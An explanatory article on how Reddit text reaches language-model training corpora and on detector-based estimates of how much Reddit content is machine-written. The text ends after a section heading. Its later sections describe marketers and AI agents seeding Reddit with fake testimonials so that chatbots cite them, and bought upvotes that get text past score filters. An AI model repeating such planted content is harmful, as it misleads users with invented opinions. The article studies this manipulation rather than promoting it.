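# Reddit as AI training data, and whether bot and machine-written posts have degraded it

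## How Reddit text reaches a language model

Reddit is a discussion website, founded in 2005, where registered users post links, questions and stories and vote on what others have posted. It is a well-known source of training text for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. OpenAI used Reddit to choose the training text for GPT-2 in 2019, and other developers have since drawn on the site in several ways. From about 2021, bots and language models have written a growing share of what appears there. Many people conclude that Reddit has become worse training data and that newer models are worse as a result. Whether they are right depends a good deal on how the text reaches a model, because each method collects different text from a different period.

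Reddit consists of subreddits, forums on a single subject with names such as r/LosAngeles. A user opens a thread with a submission, and other users reply with comments. Volunteer moderators make and enforce most of the rules in each subreddit. *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) lists about 652 million submissions and 5.6 billion comments posted in 2.9 million subreddits between June 2005 and April 2019. By the end of that period, users were adding about five million comments a day.

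Users can vote each submission or comment up or down. The score, roughly upvotes minus downvotes, is called karma, and high-scoring material rises to the top of the page. *Talking to the crowd* (2015) reports that slightly more than half of all comments had exactly one point, meaning that only the author had voted, and that another 5% had less. Several builders of training data have required at least three points, a rule that would discard well over half of all comments. The displayed score is also slightly inexact because Reddit alters it to hinder spam bots, as Baumgartner and colleagues note. Spam bots were therefore a problem on Reddit well before chatbots were.

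### What training does with text

A language model learns by predicting text. Developers split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next token based on the ones before it. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model processes a very large corpus, now often trillions of tokens. Each wrong prediction leads to a small change in its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Fine-tuning then trains the pretrained model further on a smaller set of text, such as questions paired with good answers.

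Retrieval, unlike training, does not change the model's parameters. When a user asks a question, the system fetches current web pages and adds their text to the model's input before it answers. A bad Reddit post can spoil an answer this way even if it was never in the training data, and the problem goes away once the search stops returning that post.

The usual measure of how well a model predicts a text is perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens $s_1, \dots, s_N$ it is

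$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(s_i \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})\right)$$

Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's uncertainty at each step is, on average, about the same as in a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

### Pages that Reddit users linked to

The best-known use of Reddit in training involves very little text from Reddit itself. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the GPT-2 paper, describes how Radford, Wu and colleagues used Reddit votes to select web pages. They wanted a large and varied collection, but they found much of Common Crawl, a public archive of repeated web crawls, unintelligible, and paying people to sort it would have cost too much. Instead, they took every outbound link on Reddit with at least three karma, 45 million in all, and extracted the text of the linked pages. After removing duplicates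 and all Wikipedia pages, they had slightly more than 8 million documents, which they called WebText.

OpenAI did not collect comments for WebText, so a bot's comment could not enter it. Bots could still affect such a corpus by posting links and voting for them, and a link could lead to a machine-written page elsewhere.

OpenAI then extended the collection. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) describes WebText2, which adds links from January to October 2018 under the same three-karma rule and contains 20.3 million documents. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, reports that WebText2 supplied 19 billion of the roughly 500 billion available tokens, or under 4%, but 22% of the examples used in training. Training covered WebText2 nearly three times on average, but covered less than half of the Common Crawl text even once. OpenAI's researchers chose this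 weighting because they considered WebText2 higher in quality. Outside OpenAI, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) built an open imitation, OpenWebText2, for *The Pile* from links that Reddit users had posted up to 2020.

Reddit's votes also indirectly influence which other web pages enter training corpora, an effect that token counts don't measure. Corpus builders often train a classifier, a small program that sorts documents into kinds, to pick "good" pages out of a web crawl, and they train it on examples of good pages. For GPT-3, those examples included WebText. The Pile's builders used OpenWebText2 in the same way, as Baack recounts in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a widely reused recipe for filtering web text, takes its good examples from a dataset called OpenHermes 2.5 and from r/ExplainLikeImFive, where people ask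 for simple explanations, with each question joined to its top-voted answer. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that OpenHermes 2.5 is itself synthetic. About half of the filter's good examples are therefore machine-written, so it is unlikely to keep machine-written text out.

### Archives of posts and comments

The text of Reddit conversations has mostly reached language models through Pushshift, a project that began collecting Reddit data in 2015 and released it in monthly files going back to the site's beginnings. Pushshift was meant for social scientists, but model builders found it just as convenient. Meta included Pushshift's Reddit data in the pretraining corpus for its OPT-175B model, and *OPT* (2022) describes the aim of that corpus as a broad collection "with emphasis on human-generated text".

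The fullest public account of turning such an archive into training data comes from Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, an open corpus of three trillion tokens from the Allen Institute for AI. They started from Pushshift posts dated December 2005 to March 2023 and filtered hard:

- They dropped comments under 500 characters, submissions under 400, and anything over 40,000.
- They dropped comments with fewer than three votes.
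- They dropped posts that authors had deleted, that moderators had removed, or that carried an adult label, along with everything from 26,123 banned or pornographic subreddits.
- They removed exact duplicates, partly to get rid of "copypasta", jokes that users paste again and again.

The filtering rules left 377 million documents in Dolma. Pushshift had already gathered more than 6.2 billion posts by April 2019, so at most about 6% of Reddit's posts were included. Several of the rules would also have caught the bots of that era, whose posts were often short or copied. They are less useful against chatbots, which can easily write original posts of 600 characters.

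Later projects from the same family of models have reused the archive in rewritten form. *FlexOlmo* (2025) takes the March 2023 dump behind Dolma, narrows it to 151 subreddits, and has OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rewrite the posts as exam-style questions. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists no separate Reddit source in its pretraining mix of about six trillion tokens. In the next, shorter stage, called midtraining, multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o mini produced from Reddit threads make up 5.9% of 100 billion tokens. Those questions are deliberately produced synthetic data, so they should not count as contamination, which is unlabelled machine-written text that enters a corpus by accident.

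### Crawls, licences and the closing of the site

General crawls are the least visible route. Common Crawl, run by a small nonprofit, holds more than 9.5 petabytes, but Baack stresses that it is neither the whole web nor a representative sample of it. Some large companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, also run their own crawlers. A crawl can pick up pages from reddit.com as well as Reddit text copied onto other sites. It is hard to know how much Reddit text enters a corpus this way. The composition tables of both Dolma and *Olmo 3* do not break Common Crawl down by website.

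Reddit has since made collection harder. In 2023 it changed the terms for using its API, the interface through which software requests data from the site. *Quantifying correlations between information overload and fake news during COVID-19 pandemic* (2026) lists this with similar changes at Twitter and TikTok, and puts Reddit's audience at more than 110 million daily users. According to *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, Reddit blocked most automated crawlers in the summer of 2024 and required AI companies to get licences. By August 2025 it had also barred the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine from most of its pages, so that nobody could scrape the archived copies instead.

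Google and OpenAI pay for such licences, and Google's gives it Reddit content in real time. Everyone else relies on old archives, crawls from before the block, or scraping that Reddit contests in court. The old archives are still easy to get. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), for example, describes downloading monthly Reddit files through Academic Torrents, a file-sharing service for researchers. The developers with the best access to new Reddit posts are therefore also the most exposed to any problems in them.

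AI systems also retrieve licensed and crawled Reddit text when they answer questions. Google's AI Overviews and the search engine Perplexity cited Reddit more than any other domain between August 2024 and June 2025, according to figures from the analytics company Profound cited by CJR. When a chatbot repeats something foolish from Reddit, retrieval may well be the cause, so not every such case should count as evidence about training.

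### How much, and from when

Only some developers publish what their corpora contain. Those corpora include the following amounts of text that came through Reddit.

| Corpus | What it takes | Latest Reddit material | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebText, for GPT-2 | linked pages | December 2017 | 40 GB, the whole corpus | Radford and colleagues |
| WebText2, for GPT-3 | linked pages | October 2018 | 19 billion tokens, 22% of training examples | *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* |
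| OpenWebText2, in the Pile | linked pages | 2020 | 63 GiB, 10% of the corpus by weight | Gao and colleagues |
| Dolma | submissions and comments | March 2023 | 89 billion tokens, 2.9% of the corpus | Soldaini and colleagues |

The dates in the table matter at least as much as the amounts. Few people could post fluent machine-written text in quantity before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so an archive that stops earlier contains almost none of it. Three of the four corpora end years before the release, and the fourth, Dolma, includes only four months after it out of more than seventeen years.

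New posts also don't change existing archives, so a developer who was satisfied with the Pushshift dump of March 2023 can still train on it. If Reddit has got worse, the decline affects only new text. That loss matters because an old archive contains nothing about later events, products or slang, but it is smaller than people usually claim.

Developers can select text by date more easily from an archive than from a crawl. Each Pushshift record includes the time of posting, the time of collection and any edit, so a developer can cut off the data at any month. A crawl mainly records when the crawler visited, and a page fetched in 2024 may hold a thread from 2012. The Common Crawl text behind *Olmo 3* runs to December 31, 2024, two years into the chatbot era, but that date alone doesn't show how much of the text was written recently.

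### What "data quality" means

People use the phrase for several properties, and text can have some without the others. A text can be accurate, recent or written by a human. A collection can be varied, with many subjects, styles and rare words. The phrase can also refer to measured effect, which is whether a model trained on the text does better or worse on tests than one trained on something else. For example, a sarcastic comment from last week may be false even though it is recent, written by a human and full of unusual words.

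Karma tracks none of these properties closely. Radford and colleagues claimed only that three points suggested other users found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny". Baack objects that Reddit's users are a fairly homogeneous group and that some of the voting comes from toxic communities. The classifiers have a related weakness because they score text by its resemblance to their examples. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) found that many of the documents that a DataComp-LM-type filter gave a 0% chance of being high quality were well-formed and informative. The filter may have given news articles low scores just because they do not look like answers to questions. Soldaini and colleagues dislike the term "quality filter" for this reason and call the criteria behind such filters "inherently ideological".

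They instead tested choices about the data by training models of 1.2 billion parameters on up to 150 billion tokens, changing one choice at a time and comparing results on eight tasks. Surprisingly, Reddit data worked better when they treated every comment as a separate document than when they kept threads together, although a human reader would surely prefer the whole conversation. Models trained only on web crawls also predicted text from a wide range of fields less well, as measured by perplexity, than models trained on several kinds of source, which is some evidence that variety measurably helps. Still, the models were small and the tasks few, so the experiments would have missed any effect that appears only in larger models or on other tests.

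*Olmo 3* provides the clearest example of machine-written text improving a model's measured performance. In a trial run of 10 billion tokens, replacing half of the ordinary web text with the machine-written Reddit questions raised scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, by 3 points. Some of that gain probably comes from practice with the format. The choice of subreddits may also have contributed, since the similar recipe in *FlexOlmo* picked them with search queries adapted from MMLU's test questions. Even so, whether a machine wrote the text and whether the text makes models worse are separate questions. The claim that Reddit has degraded models concerns measured effect, and the other properties matter to it as possible causes.

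### The four links in the claim

Machine-written posts on Reddit could have harmed models only if they were common on the platform, developers collected them, the developers' filters missed them, and they made the resulting models worse.

Surveys with automatic detectors, Reddit's own records, moderators' reports and field experiments can show how common bot and machine-written posts are. Corpus documentation, crawl dates and licences can show whether developers collect them, but this record is thin for commercial models, whose makers disclose little or nothing about their data. Studies of real web crawls can show what gets through the filters. The evidence on harm consists of theory about what happens when models train on the output of earlier models, and experiments that do this once or many times. Deployed models show only the final result, and so much else changes from one model to the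 next that a worse result would not by itself point to Reddit data as the cause.

A little arithmetic shows how the first three links combine. Let $p$ be the prevalence of machine-written text among the posts collected, and let $r_m$ and $r_h$ be the fractions of machine-written and human text that pass the filter. The machine-written share of what remains is

$$c = \frac{p\,r_m}{p\,r_m + (1-p)\,r_h}$$

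and multiplying $c$ by Reddit's share of the corpus gives the contamination that Reddit contributes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one post in ten is machine-written and the filter is indifferent. In a corpus with Dolma's 2.9% of Reddit text, about 0.3% of all tokens would then be machine-written posts from Reddit. If the filter let machine-written text through at twice the rate of human text, the figure would be about 0.5%. If the developer gave Reddit the 22% weight that WebText2 had in GPT-3, an indifferent filter would leave 2.2%. How much damage such shares can do is a question for the training experiments, and the value of $p$ is something that people have tried to measure directly.

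## How much of Reddit is machine-written, according to detectors

Reddit posts aren't labeled as written by a person or a language model, so estimates of prevalence, the $p$ in the formula above, come mostly from detectors, programs that guess a text's origin from its wording. Their raw results for Reddit range from about 2% to 15%, but much of that spread comes from comparing different things. On the best recent data, about 2% of comments longer than 50 words are machine-written, compared with about 12% of submissions.

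### How detectors work

Some detectors are statistical tests, which need no labelled examples. They exploit the tendency of language models to choose probable words. Fast-DetectGPT, a widely used test, runs a text through a small language model and compares the tokens in the text with others that the small model might have put in the same places. Its score is

$$d(x) = \frac{\log p(x) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

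where $\log p(x)$ is the log-probability of the actual text, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over the alternatives. Machine-written text usually scores higher than human text because people make less predictable choices. The software converts the score into a probability that the text is machine-written, and the researcher sets a threshold above which a text counts as flagged.

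Such a test measures how predictable a text is, so a human-written post can also get a high score if it is a copied joke or repeats one line fifty times.

Trained classifiers instead learn from labelled examples. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, built one called OSM-Det. They fine-tuned Longformer, a pretrained language model suited to long texts, on about 29 million machine-written and 14 million human samples. The human samples included posts from Reddit, Medium (a blogging site) and Quora (a question-and-answer site), all from 2018 to 2021, before most of today's language models existed. For the machine-written samples, the researchers had models polish those posts or answer the same questions. The companies Pangram and GPTZero sell their own classifiers.

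On Sun and colleagues' test set, eight statistical tests were right 62% to 73% of the time, and OSM-Det was right 98% of the time. The comparison somewhat favored OSM-Det, which had trained on text from the same collection, while the statistical tests relied on GPT-2, a model from 2019. When Sun and colleagues left the social media posts out of the training data, OSM-Det's accuracy on Reddit text fell to 63%, which is a reason to be wary of using off-the-shelf detectors on Reddit.

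*Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) uses Fast-DetectGPT for its Reddit survey, partly because trained classifiers do badly on unfamiliar kinds of text and would have been slow to run on millions of posts. But *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Fast-DetectGPT could reliably detect text from only one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, in Reddit comments. A survey that uses it probably misses a good deal of text from other models.

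The best commercial detectors seem to be considerably better. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and an open-source detector on texts of varying subject and length. Pangram almost never mistook human writing for machine writing or the reverse. It mostly kept this accuracy on passages under 50 words and on machine text rewritten by "humanizer" software to avoid detection. The other detectors were less consistent on these texts.

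### From flagged posts to machine-written posts

The share of posts that a detector flags is not the prevalence. A detector has a false positive rate, $f$, which is the fraction of human texts that it wrongly flags, and a sensitivity, $s$, which is the fraction of machine-written texts that it catches. If a share $p$ of posts is machine-written, the detector will flag a share

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

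and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

The correction makes a large difference on Reddit. OSM-Det flagged 2.45% of Reddit comments at the end of Sun and colleagues' survey, in July 2024. It also flagged 1.70% of 53,321 Reddit texts that they knew to be human. A sensitivity of 98% is an assumption, but it fits the detector's 98.4% accuracy on the Reddit part of the test set. Rounding the flagged share to 2.5%,

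$$p = \frac{0.025-0.017}{0.98-0.017} \approx 0.008$$

or about 0.8%, a third of the raw figure. In a batch of 10,000 comments, roughly 83 would be machine-written and OSM-Det would catch 81 of them, but it would also flag 169 human comments. Two out of three flagged comments would be human. On Medium, where OSM-Det flagged 37% of articles, the same correction barely matters and leaves 36.6%.

The false positive rate is uncertain. From January to November 2022, before ChatGPT's release, OSM-Det flagged only about 1.3% of Reddit comments. A false positive rate of 1.7% must be too high for those comments, because it would give a prevalence below zero. If every comment flagged in those months was written by a human, the false positive rate is 1.3% and the estimate for 2024 rises to 1.2%. Sensitivity may also be lower than it was on the test set, because real users' prompts differ from the researchers'.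 If OSM-Det caught only half of the machine-written comments, prevalence would be 1.7% with the higher false positive rate and 2.5% with the lower one. The survey therefore suggests that roughly 1% to 2.5% of long comments were machine-written in mid-2024, with the lower end more likely if the detector works as well as it did in testing.

Even a poor detector can produce a figure of this size. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that an old OpenAI detector, made for GPT-2, flagged 1.7% of 59,947 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of posts by other users. The same detector was right only 62% of the time in Sun and colleagues' comparison. Some of the flagged posts may have been machine-written, but if false positives fall more heavily on some groups of writers, small differences between subreddits are weak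 evidence that one has more machine-written posts than another.

### Comments and submissions, 2022 to 2024

Sun and colleagues surveyed 982,440 English Reddit comments of at least 150 characters, a minimum they set because OSM-Det's accuracy dropped to about 94% on shorter texts. Their length and language rules removed only about 4% of the collected comments. That is very few for a site full of one-line replies, so the collection probably favoured long comments even before filtering.

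The flagged share on Reddit rose to 2.4% in January 2023 and 2.9% in February, then stayed between 1.9% and 3.0% until the survey ended. On Medium it climbed from 1.8% to 37% between January 2022 and October 2024. On Quora it reached 39% in August 2023 and fell back to about 20% by the autumn of 2024. In a simple word count, words that chatbots overuse, such as "crucial" and "additionally", also became more common on Medium and Quora but stayed rare on Reddit. Sun and colleagues suggest that in-jokes and slang are hard for models to imitate and that Reddit users vote down text that sounds too smooth. Those explanations are plausible, but the survey did not test them.

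La Cava and colleagues looked for concentrations of machine-written text within Reddit. They picked 51 subreddits by hand from the thousand with the most subscribers and took all posts from January 2022 to December 2024 from Pushshift archives. They kept only texts of at least 250 tokens, which left 9.0 million comments (about 24% of the total) and 2.1 million submissions (about 52%). They counted a text as machine-written only if Fast-DetectGPT gave it a probability of at least 0.99. Their highest figures were as follows.

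| Type of community | Highest month, comments | Highest quarter, submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | r/askscience, 6.3% (July 2023) | r/CryptoCurrency, 6.0% (third quarter of 2023) |
| Social support | r/malefashionadvice, 7.7% (July 2023) | r/tifu, 4.2% (second quarter of 2024) |
| Discussion | r/politics, 1.3% (September 2023) | r/changemyview, 3.5% (third quarter of 2024) |
| Identity | r/teenagers, 8.5% (February 2023) | r/socialism, 7.5% (fourth quarter of 2022) |
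| Casual chat | r/funny, 3.1% (May 2023) | r/CasualConversation, 3.3% (third quarter of 2024) |

These peaks are higher than the typical values. With 51 subreddits and 36 months, a few high figures would turn up by chance, particularly in months with few long comments. The two highest peaks in the identity group also look like weak evidence of chatbot use. Fast-DetectGPT was already flagging text in r/teenagers before ChatGPT came out, and the researchers read some of it and found repetitive posts without punctuation. They attribute these to earlier text generators, but people pasting the same line over and over would produce the same result. The peak in r/socialism falls in a quarter when ChatGPT was available for only the last month. By contrast, r/SuicideWatch and r/mentalhealth had hardly any flagged comments.

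La Cava and colleagues call machine-written text "marginally present" and decline to give an exact overall prevalence. Their data on users allow a rough guess. At the height of adoption, about 2% of active users posted any flagged comments, and later about a fifth of those users' comments were flagged. If these users commented about as often as everyone else, roughly 0.4% of long comments were machine-written. The researchers report that lowering the detection threshold from 0.99 to 0.95 doubles their estimates, which would raise this figure to 0.8%. The match with the corrected figure from OSM-Det is partly luck, since the samples and detectors differ, but neither survey supports the idea that chatbots wrote a large share of Reddit's comments in those years.

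Flagged text is concentrated in a few accounts, so removing a small number of heavy users from the training data could remove much of the problem. Filtering by votes looks less promising. La Cava and colleagues compared the scores of flagged and unflagged comments in 102 combinations of subreddit and month. In 76 of them there was no reliable difference. Flagged comments scored higher in 25 of the other 26, and lower only in r/worldnews in June 2023. They were also longer, which may partly explain their higher scores, and the comparison did not control for topic or the author's popularity. Among submissions, where there was a reliable difference, flagged text more often scored lower. Even so, a rule such as Dolma's minimum of three votes is unlikely to remove many machine-written comments.

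*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* compares how informational communities, where people ask factual questions, and other communities changed after ChatGPT's release. Machine-written comments fell by 5.7% in the informational communities relative to the others (confidence interval 0.7% to 11.2%), even though a chatbot can answer factual questions with no effort from the poster. For submissions, the estimated rise relative to other communities was smaller than a 5.1% share of machine-written posts would cause, but the margin of error included larger rises. This comparison cannot measure how much of Reddit is machine-written, because it would show no difference if chatbot text had doubled in every community.

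### What browser extensions found in 2026

The archive surveys end in 2024. The largest samples for later years come from companies that sell detectors and offer browser extensions that check posts as a user scrolls past them.

*AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* (Spero, 2026), by Pangram's chief executive, reports the first results from the company's extension. The data cover 1,002,627 items from users who agreed to share them, collected after the extension launched on April 24, 2026. Pangram counted each item once and excluded anything of 50 words or fewer. About 368,000 of the items (36.7%) came from Reddit, and Pangram's detector flagged 4.4% of these as machine-written. Replies made up 72% of the Reddit items, and the detector classified 98.1% of them as human-written. It flagged 11.6% of top-level posts, which Reddit calls submissions, as machine-written.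 After adjusting for length, Spero still found top-level posts 5.25 times as likely as replies to be flagged.

*Scrolling through ghosts* (Mangla and Cui, 2026) draws on 43 million posts that users scanned with a similar extension from GPTZero between February 23 and October 31, 2026. From July to October, the detector flagged 18% of posts across five social networks but about 5% of those on Reddit. Reddit's share was 4.8% in an earlier running tally of about three million texts on GPTZero's *AI Vision* page.

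The table compares Reddit with the other platforms. The Pangram figures cover fully machine-written items between April and June 2026 and come from the chart in The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*.

| Platform | Pangram, 50 to 250 words | Pangram, over 250 words | GPTZero, running tally | GPTZero, July to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% | 39.5% | 42% |
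| Medium | 28% | 31% | 22.3% | not given |
| X (formerly Twitter) | 9% | 29% | 9.0% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% | 16.8% | not given |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% | 4.8% | about 5% |

Mangla and Cui also put Facebook at 25% and YouTube at about 5%. The two companies use different detectors and have different customers, so their agreement on Reddit is some evidence that the estimates are accurate. Reddit has much less machine-written text than LinkedIn on all of these measures. Among longer posts, however, its share is equal to or slightly above Substack's, despite Reddit's reputation as the place to find real people.

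The reliability of the low Reddit figures depends on the detector's false positive rate. Pangram claims a rate of 0.01%, and correcting for so few false positives would barely change the figures. Jabarian and Imas's test of an earlier version of Pangram supports a weaker claim, that it could keep the rate to 0.5% or less without missing much machine-written text. If the rate on Reddit were 0.5% and the detector caught 98% of machine-written text, the overall figure would fall from 4.4% to 4.0%, and the figure for replies from 1.9% to 1.4%. GPTZero claims fewer than one false positive in 50,000 for essay-length texts, but few Reddit comments are that long.

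Smaller vendor studies give higher numbers and deserve less weight. Originality.ai, which also sells detectors, has put the machine-written share of Reddit at 14.7% for 2025. That would be a reasonable estimate for longer items or top-level posts, where Pangram's figures are close to it, but it would conflict with every larger survey as an estimate for all Reddit text. The company's work on LinkedIn shows how much the choice of posts can matter. According to the trade news site PPC Land, its finding of 53.7% "likely AI" there came from 3,368 long posts by 99 influential profiles. People with such profiles have unusual reasons to post long and often, so they don't represent LinkedIn as a whole.

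Pangram reports on its *AI Internet Map* page that 3% of links shared on Reddit lead to machine-written content, but gives no date or method for the figure. Such links matter for corpora like WebText, which collect the pages Reddit users link to. The marketing agency Siege Media has published results for a sample of 802 Reddit posts. The agency advises brands on how to earn citations in AI answers, and the posts of interest to such a business are not a random sample of Reddit. This selection problem is larger than the error from chance, which would be about two and a half percentage points either way for a result near 15%.

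### Why the figures differ

The most important difference is between comments and submissions. Sun and colleagues studied only comments, so their corrected estimate of around 1% for 2024 should be compared with Pangram's 1.9% for replies in 2026, not its 11.6% for top-level posts or its 4.4% for the mixture. On that comparison, the rise over two years looks modest, although different detectors and samples make any trend uncertain. Submissions have no equally good baseline, because La Cava and colleagues, who did examine them, reported mainly peaks and used a detector set to flag very little.

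Archives and browser extensions also sample Reddit differently. An archive includes posts that almost nobody read, while an extension records what appeared on a user's screen. That depends on which subreddits the person follows, how Reddit ranks posts, and whether moderators had already removed the post. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* treats this as the strength of Pangram's data, because it shows how much machine-written text people actually encounter. It is a drawback for studying training data, because a company that receives Reddit's whole feed also gets the unread posts, and an extension can't measure what share of the feed they make up.

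Spero told 404 Media that the results are probably a "lower bound", since people who install a detector are more likely to mute accounts that post machine-written text. That may well be so, but these people may also spend more time than average in communities about technology or marketing, where the subject attracts chatbot users, and this would raise the results. It is hard to say which effect is larger on Reddit.

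The surveys also define "machine-written" differently. OSM-Det was trained on human posts that a model had polished, so it should flag some comments whose ideas and first draft came from a person. Pangram separates fully machine-written text from AI-assisted text. On X, it classified 23.9% of long articles as fully machine-written and another 22.9% as mixed or assisted, so counting both nearly doubles the result. GPTZero also has a "mixed" label, which it gave to 3% of recent posts across the five networks in its survey. The broader count is the relevant one for readers who feel cheated by any use of a chatbot, but which count matters for training is less clear, because a polished post may still contain a fact or an experience that no model could have supplied.

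### Shares of posts and shares of words

A language model trains on tokens, so a corpus builder needs to know what share of the words is machine-written. The surveys count posts. If machine-written posts have an average length of $L_m$ words and human posts $L_h$, the share of words is

$$w = \frac{p\,L_m}{p\,L_m + (1-p)\,L_h}$$

In the discussion subreddits that La Cava and colleagues studied, comments flagged as machine-written averaged 419 words and unflagged ones 253. At those lengths, if 1% of comments were machine-written, they would contain about 1.6% of the words.

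Pangram's figures show a larger effect. If its rates of 3% for shorter items, 13% for items longer than 250 words and 4.4% overall all cover the same Reddit items, about one item in seven was in the longer group. If the shorter items averaged 100 words and the longer ones 400, the 4.4% of items that were machine-written would contain 6.9% of the words.

Setting a minimum length affects the machine-written share of posts much more than the share of words. Pangram left out items of 50 words or fewer, which are common on Reddit and which people rarely generate with a chatbot. If the example included another 1,000 comments, all written by humans and averaging 20 words, the machine-written share of posts would fall by half, to 2.2%, while the share of words would fall only slightly, to 6.1%. Including short comments can therefore greatly lower the reported percentage of posts with little change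 in the text used to train a model.

Training filters usually discard short text, which raises the machine-written share of what remains. Dolma's 500-character minimum for comments, about 90 words, removes mainly human ones, so machine-written text passes at a higher rate than human text ($r_m > r_h$ in the earlier formula). A stricter filter that kept only items over 250 words would raise the machine-written share from 4.4% to 13%, by Pangram's figures. Machine-written Reddit text would still be a small part of a large mixed corpus. If new Reddit text made up 2.9% of the tokens, as older Reddit text did in Dolma, and 7% of its words were machine-written, those words would make up about 0.2% of the corpus.

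### Evasion and false positives

False positives raise the raw estimates, while evasion lowers them. Where machine-written text is rare, as in Reddit comments, false positives can make up most of what a detector flags. They matter much less on LinkedIn, where machine-written text is more common. Subtracting a known false positive rate corrects for this only if the rate stays constant, and it may not. La Cava and colleagues point out that people may be picking up habits of expression from chatbots. If so, a false positive rate measured on writing from 2022 is too low for human writing in 2026, and some of the apparent growth in machine-written text is human writing that has become more like ChatGPT's.

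Evasion is harder to correct for. A person can ask a model for spelling mistakes and lower-case letters, edit the output by hand, or run it through a humanizer. Researchers can measure how well a detector works against particular tricks, but the sensitivity in the formula should be the average over all the machine-written text that people post, including text disguised in ways the researchers have not thought of. If Pangram caught half of the machine-written text on Reddit, its 4.4% would mean a true prevalence of nearly 9%. Detectors probably miss a larger share of commercial and covert posts than of casual ones, because a company that plants product recommendations has a strong reason to hide its use of a model, while a student who pastes in an answer from ChatGPT has little.

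## What platform records, moderators and field experiments show

A text detector judges a post by its wording alone. Reddit can also see how old an account is, how fast it posts and which accounts vote for it, and moderators can compare a suspicious comment with its author's other posts and comments. This evidence can expose a copied post or a bought vote, which a detector would miss. It is less useful for estimating how common bot and machine-written posts are, because Reddit and its moderators can count only what they catch.

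### Bots before ChatGPT

In *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman, 2023), an interview study of moderators, a moderator of r/Zelda recalled that before ChatGPT they used to find comments that bots had copied from other users, and others written by Markov generators, simple programs that choose each word based only on the few words before it. A search will usually find the original of a copied comment, and Markov text soon stops making sense.

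GPT-3 made bots harder to spot. In October 2020 the programmer Philip Winston found that an account called thegentlemetre had been using GPT-3 to answer questions on r/AskReddit, one of the site's largest forums, for about a week. The account posted about once a minute, a pace no person could have kept up, and a slower bot might have lasted longer.

People also manipulated Reddit without language models. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) recounts how a Forbes journalist paid an agency $200 in 2017 to push a fake story up the site. In December 2019 Reddit banned 61 accounts and a subreddit over a Russian operation that had spread leaked British trade documents. Reddit acted on information from Graphika, an outside research firm.

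### What each kind of unwanted post does to a corpus

The word "bot" covers several activities, and they affect training data differently.

| Activity | Usual motive | Effect on a training corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Copied reposts | earning karma, so that an account looks established | duplicates, which are easy to remove if the wording hasn't changed |
| Templated spam | selling things, scams, links | many near-copies, which exact matching misses |
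| Machine-written posts under human-looking accounts | karma, influence, or help with writing | new text that passes duplicate and length filters |
| Bought votes | raising or burying a post | no new text, but the wrong text passes a minimum score |
| Planted marketing | getting chatbots to recommend a product | invented opinions and experiences, whoever wrote them |

Spammers often combine these. A moderator of r/news told Lloyd and colleagues about an attempt to sway a political narrative with accounts that had first built up karma through automated comments. Many subreddits require a minimum amount of karma to post, and the harmless early comments earn it. A corpus would include those comments too, and they may far outnumber the posts they were meant to enable.

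On November 2, 2026, Novaknown found a seller offering upvotes at two cents each, from accounts at least six months old, delivered at 50 an hour so that the rise looks natural. A new post starts with one point, so two upvotes, costing four cents, would lift it to three, the minimum score for links in WebText and comments in Dolma. Reddit revokes nearly two million fake votes a day, but a copy of the site made before the votes are revoked will keep the inflated score.

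Planted marketing is the newest activity in the table, at least in its current form. According to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026), marketers plant posts in the hope that ChatGPT or Gemini will repeat them as users' honest opinions. The founder of ReachLLM, an agency that does this, said that ChatGPT had cited some of its posts within a day and that Reddit had since taken some of them down. The agency responds by continuing to post. Some of its clients have also done well by creating their own subreddits, where they are the moderators and so avoid one of the main checks on what they post.

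Mashable's *AI is fueling Reddit's spam problem* (2026) reports that moderators of the supplement forum r/biohackers restricted posts about peptides and hormone treatment in the spring of 2026, after finding that sellers had systematically seeded the community. The OECD's *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, adds that marketing firms used AI agents to do this. The entry's summary is labeled "AI generated".

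A fake testimonial is bad data whether a marketer or a chatbot wrote it, but even a perfect detector of machine-written text would miss the marketer's. Estimates of how many posts are machine-written therefore leave out part of the damage that spam can do to a corpus.

### What Reddit's enforcement figures count

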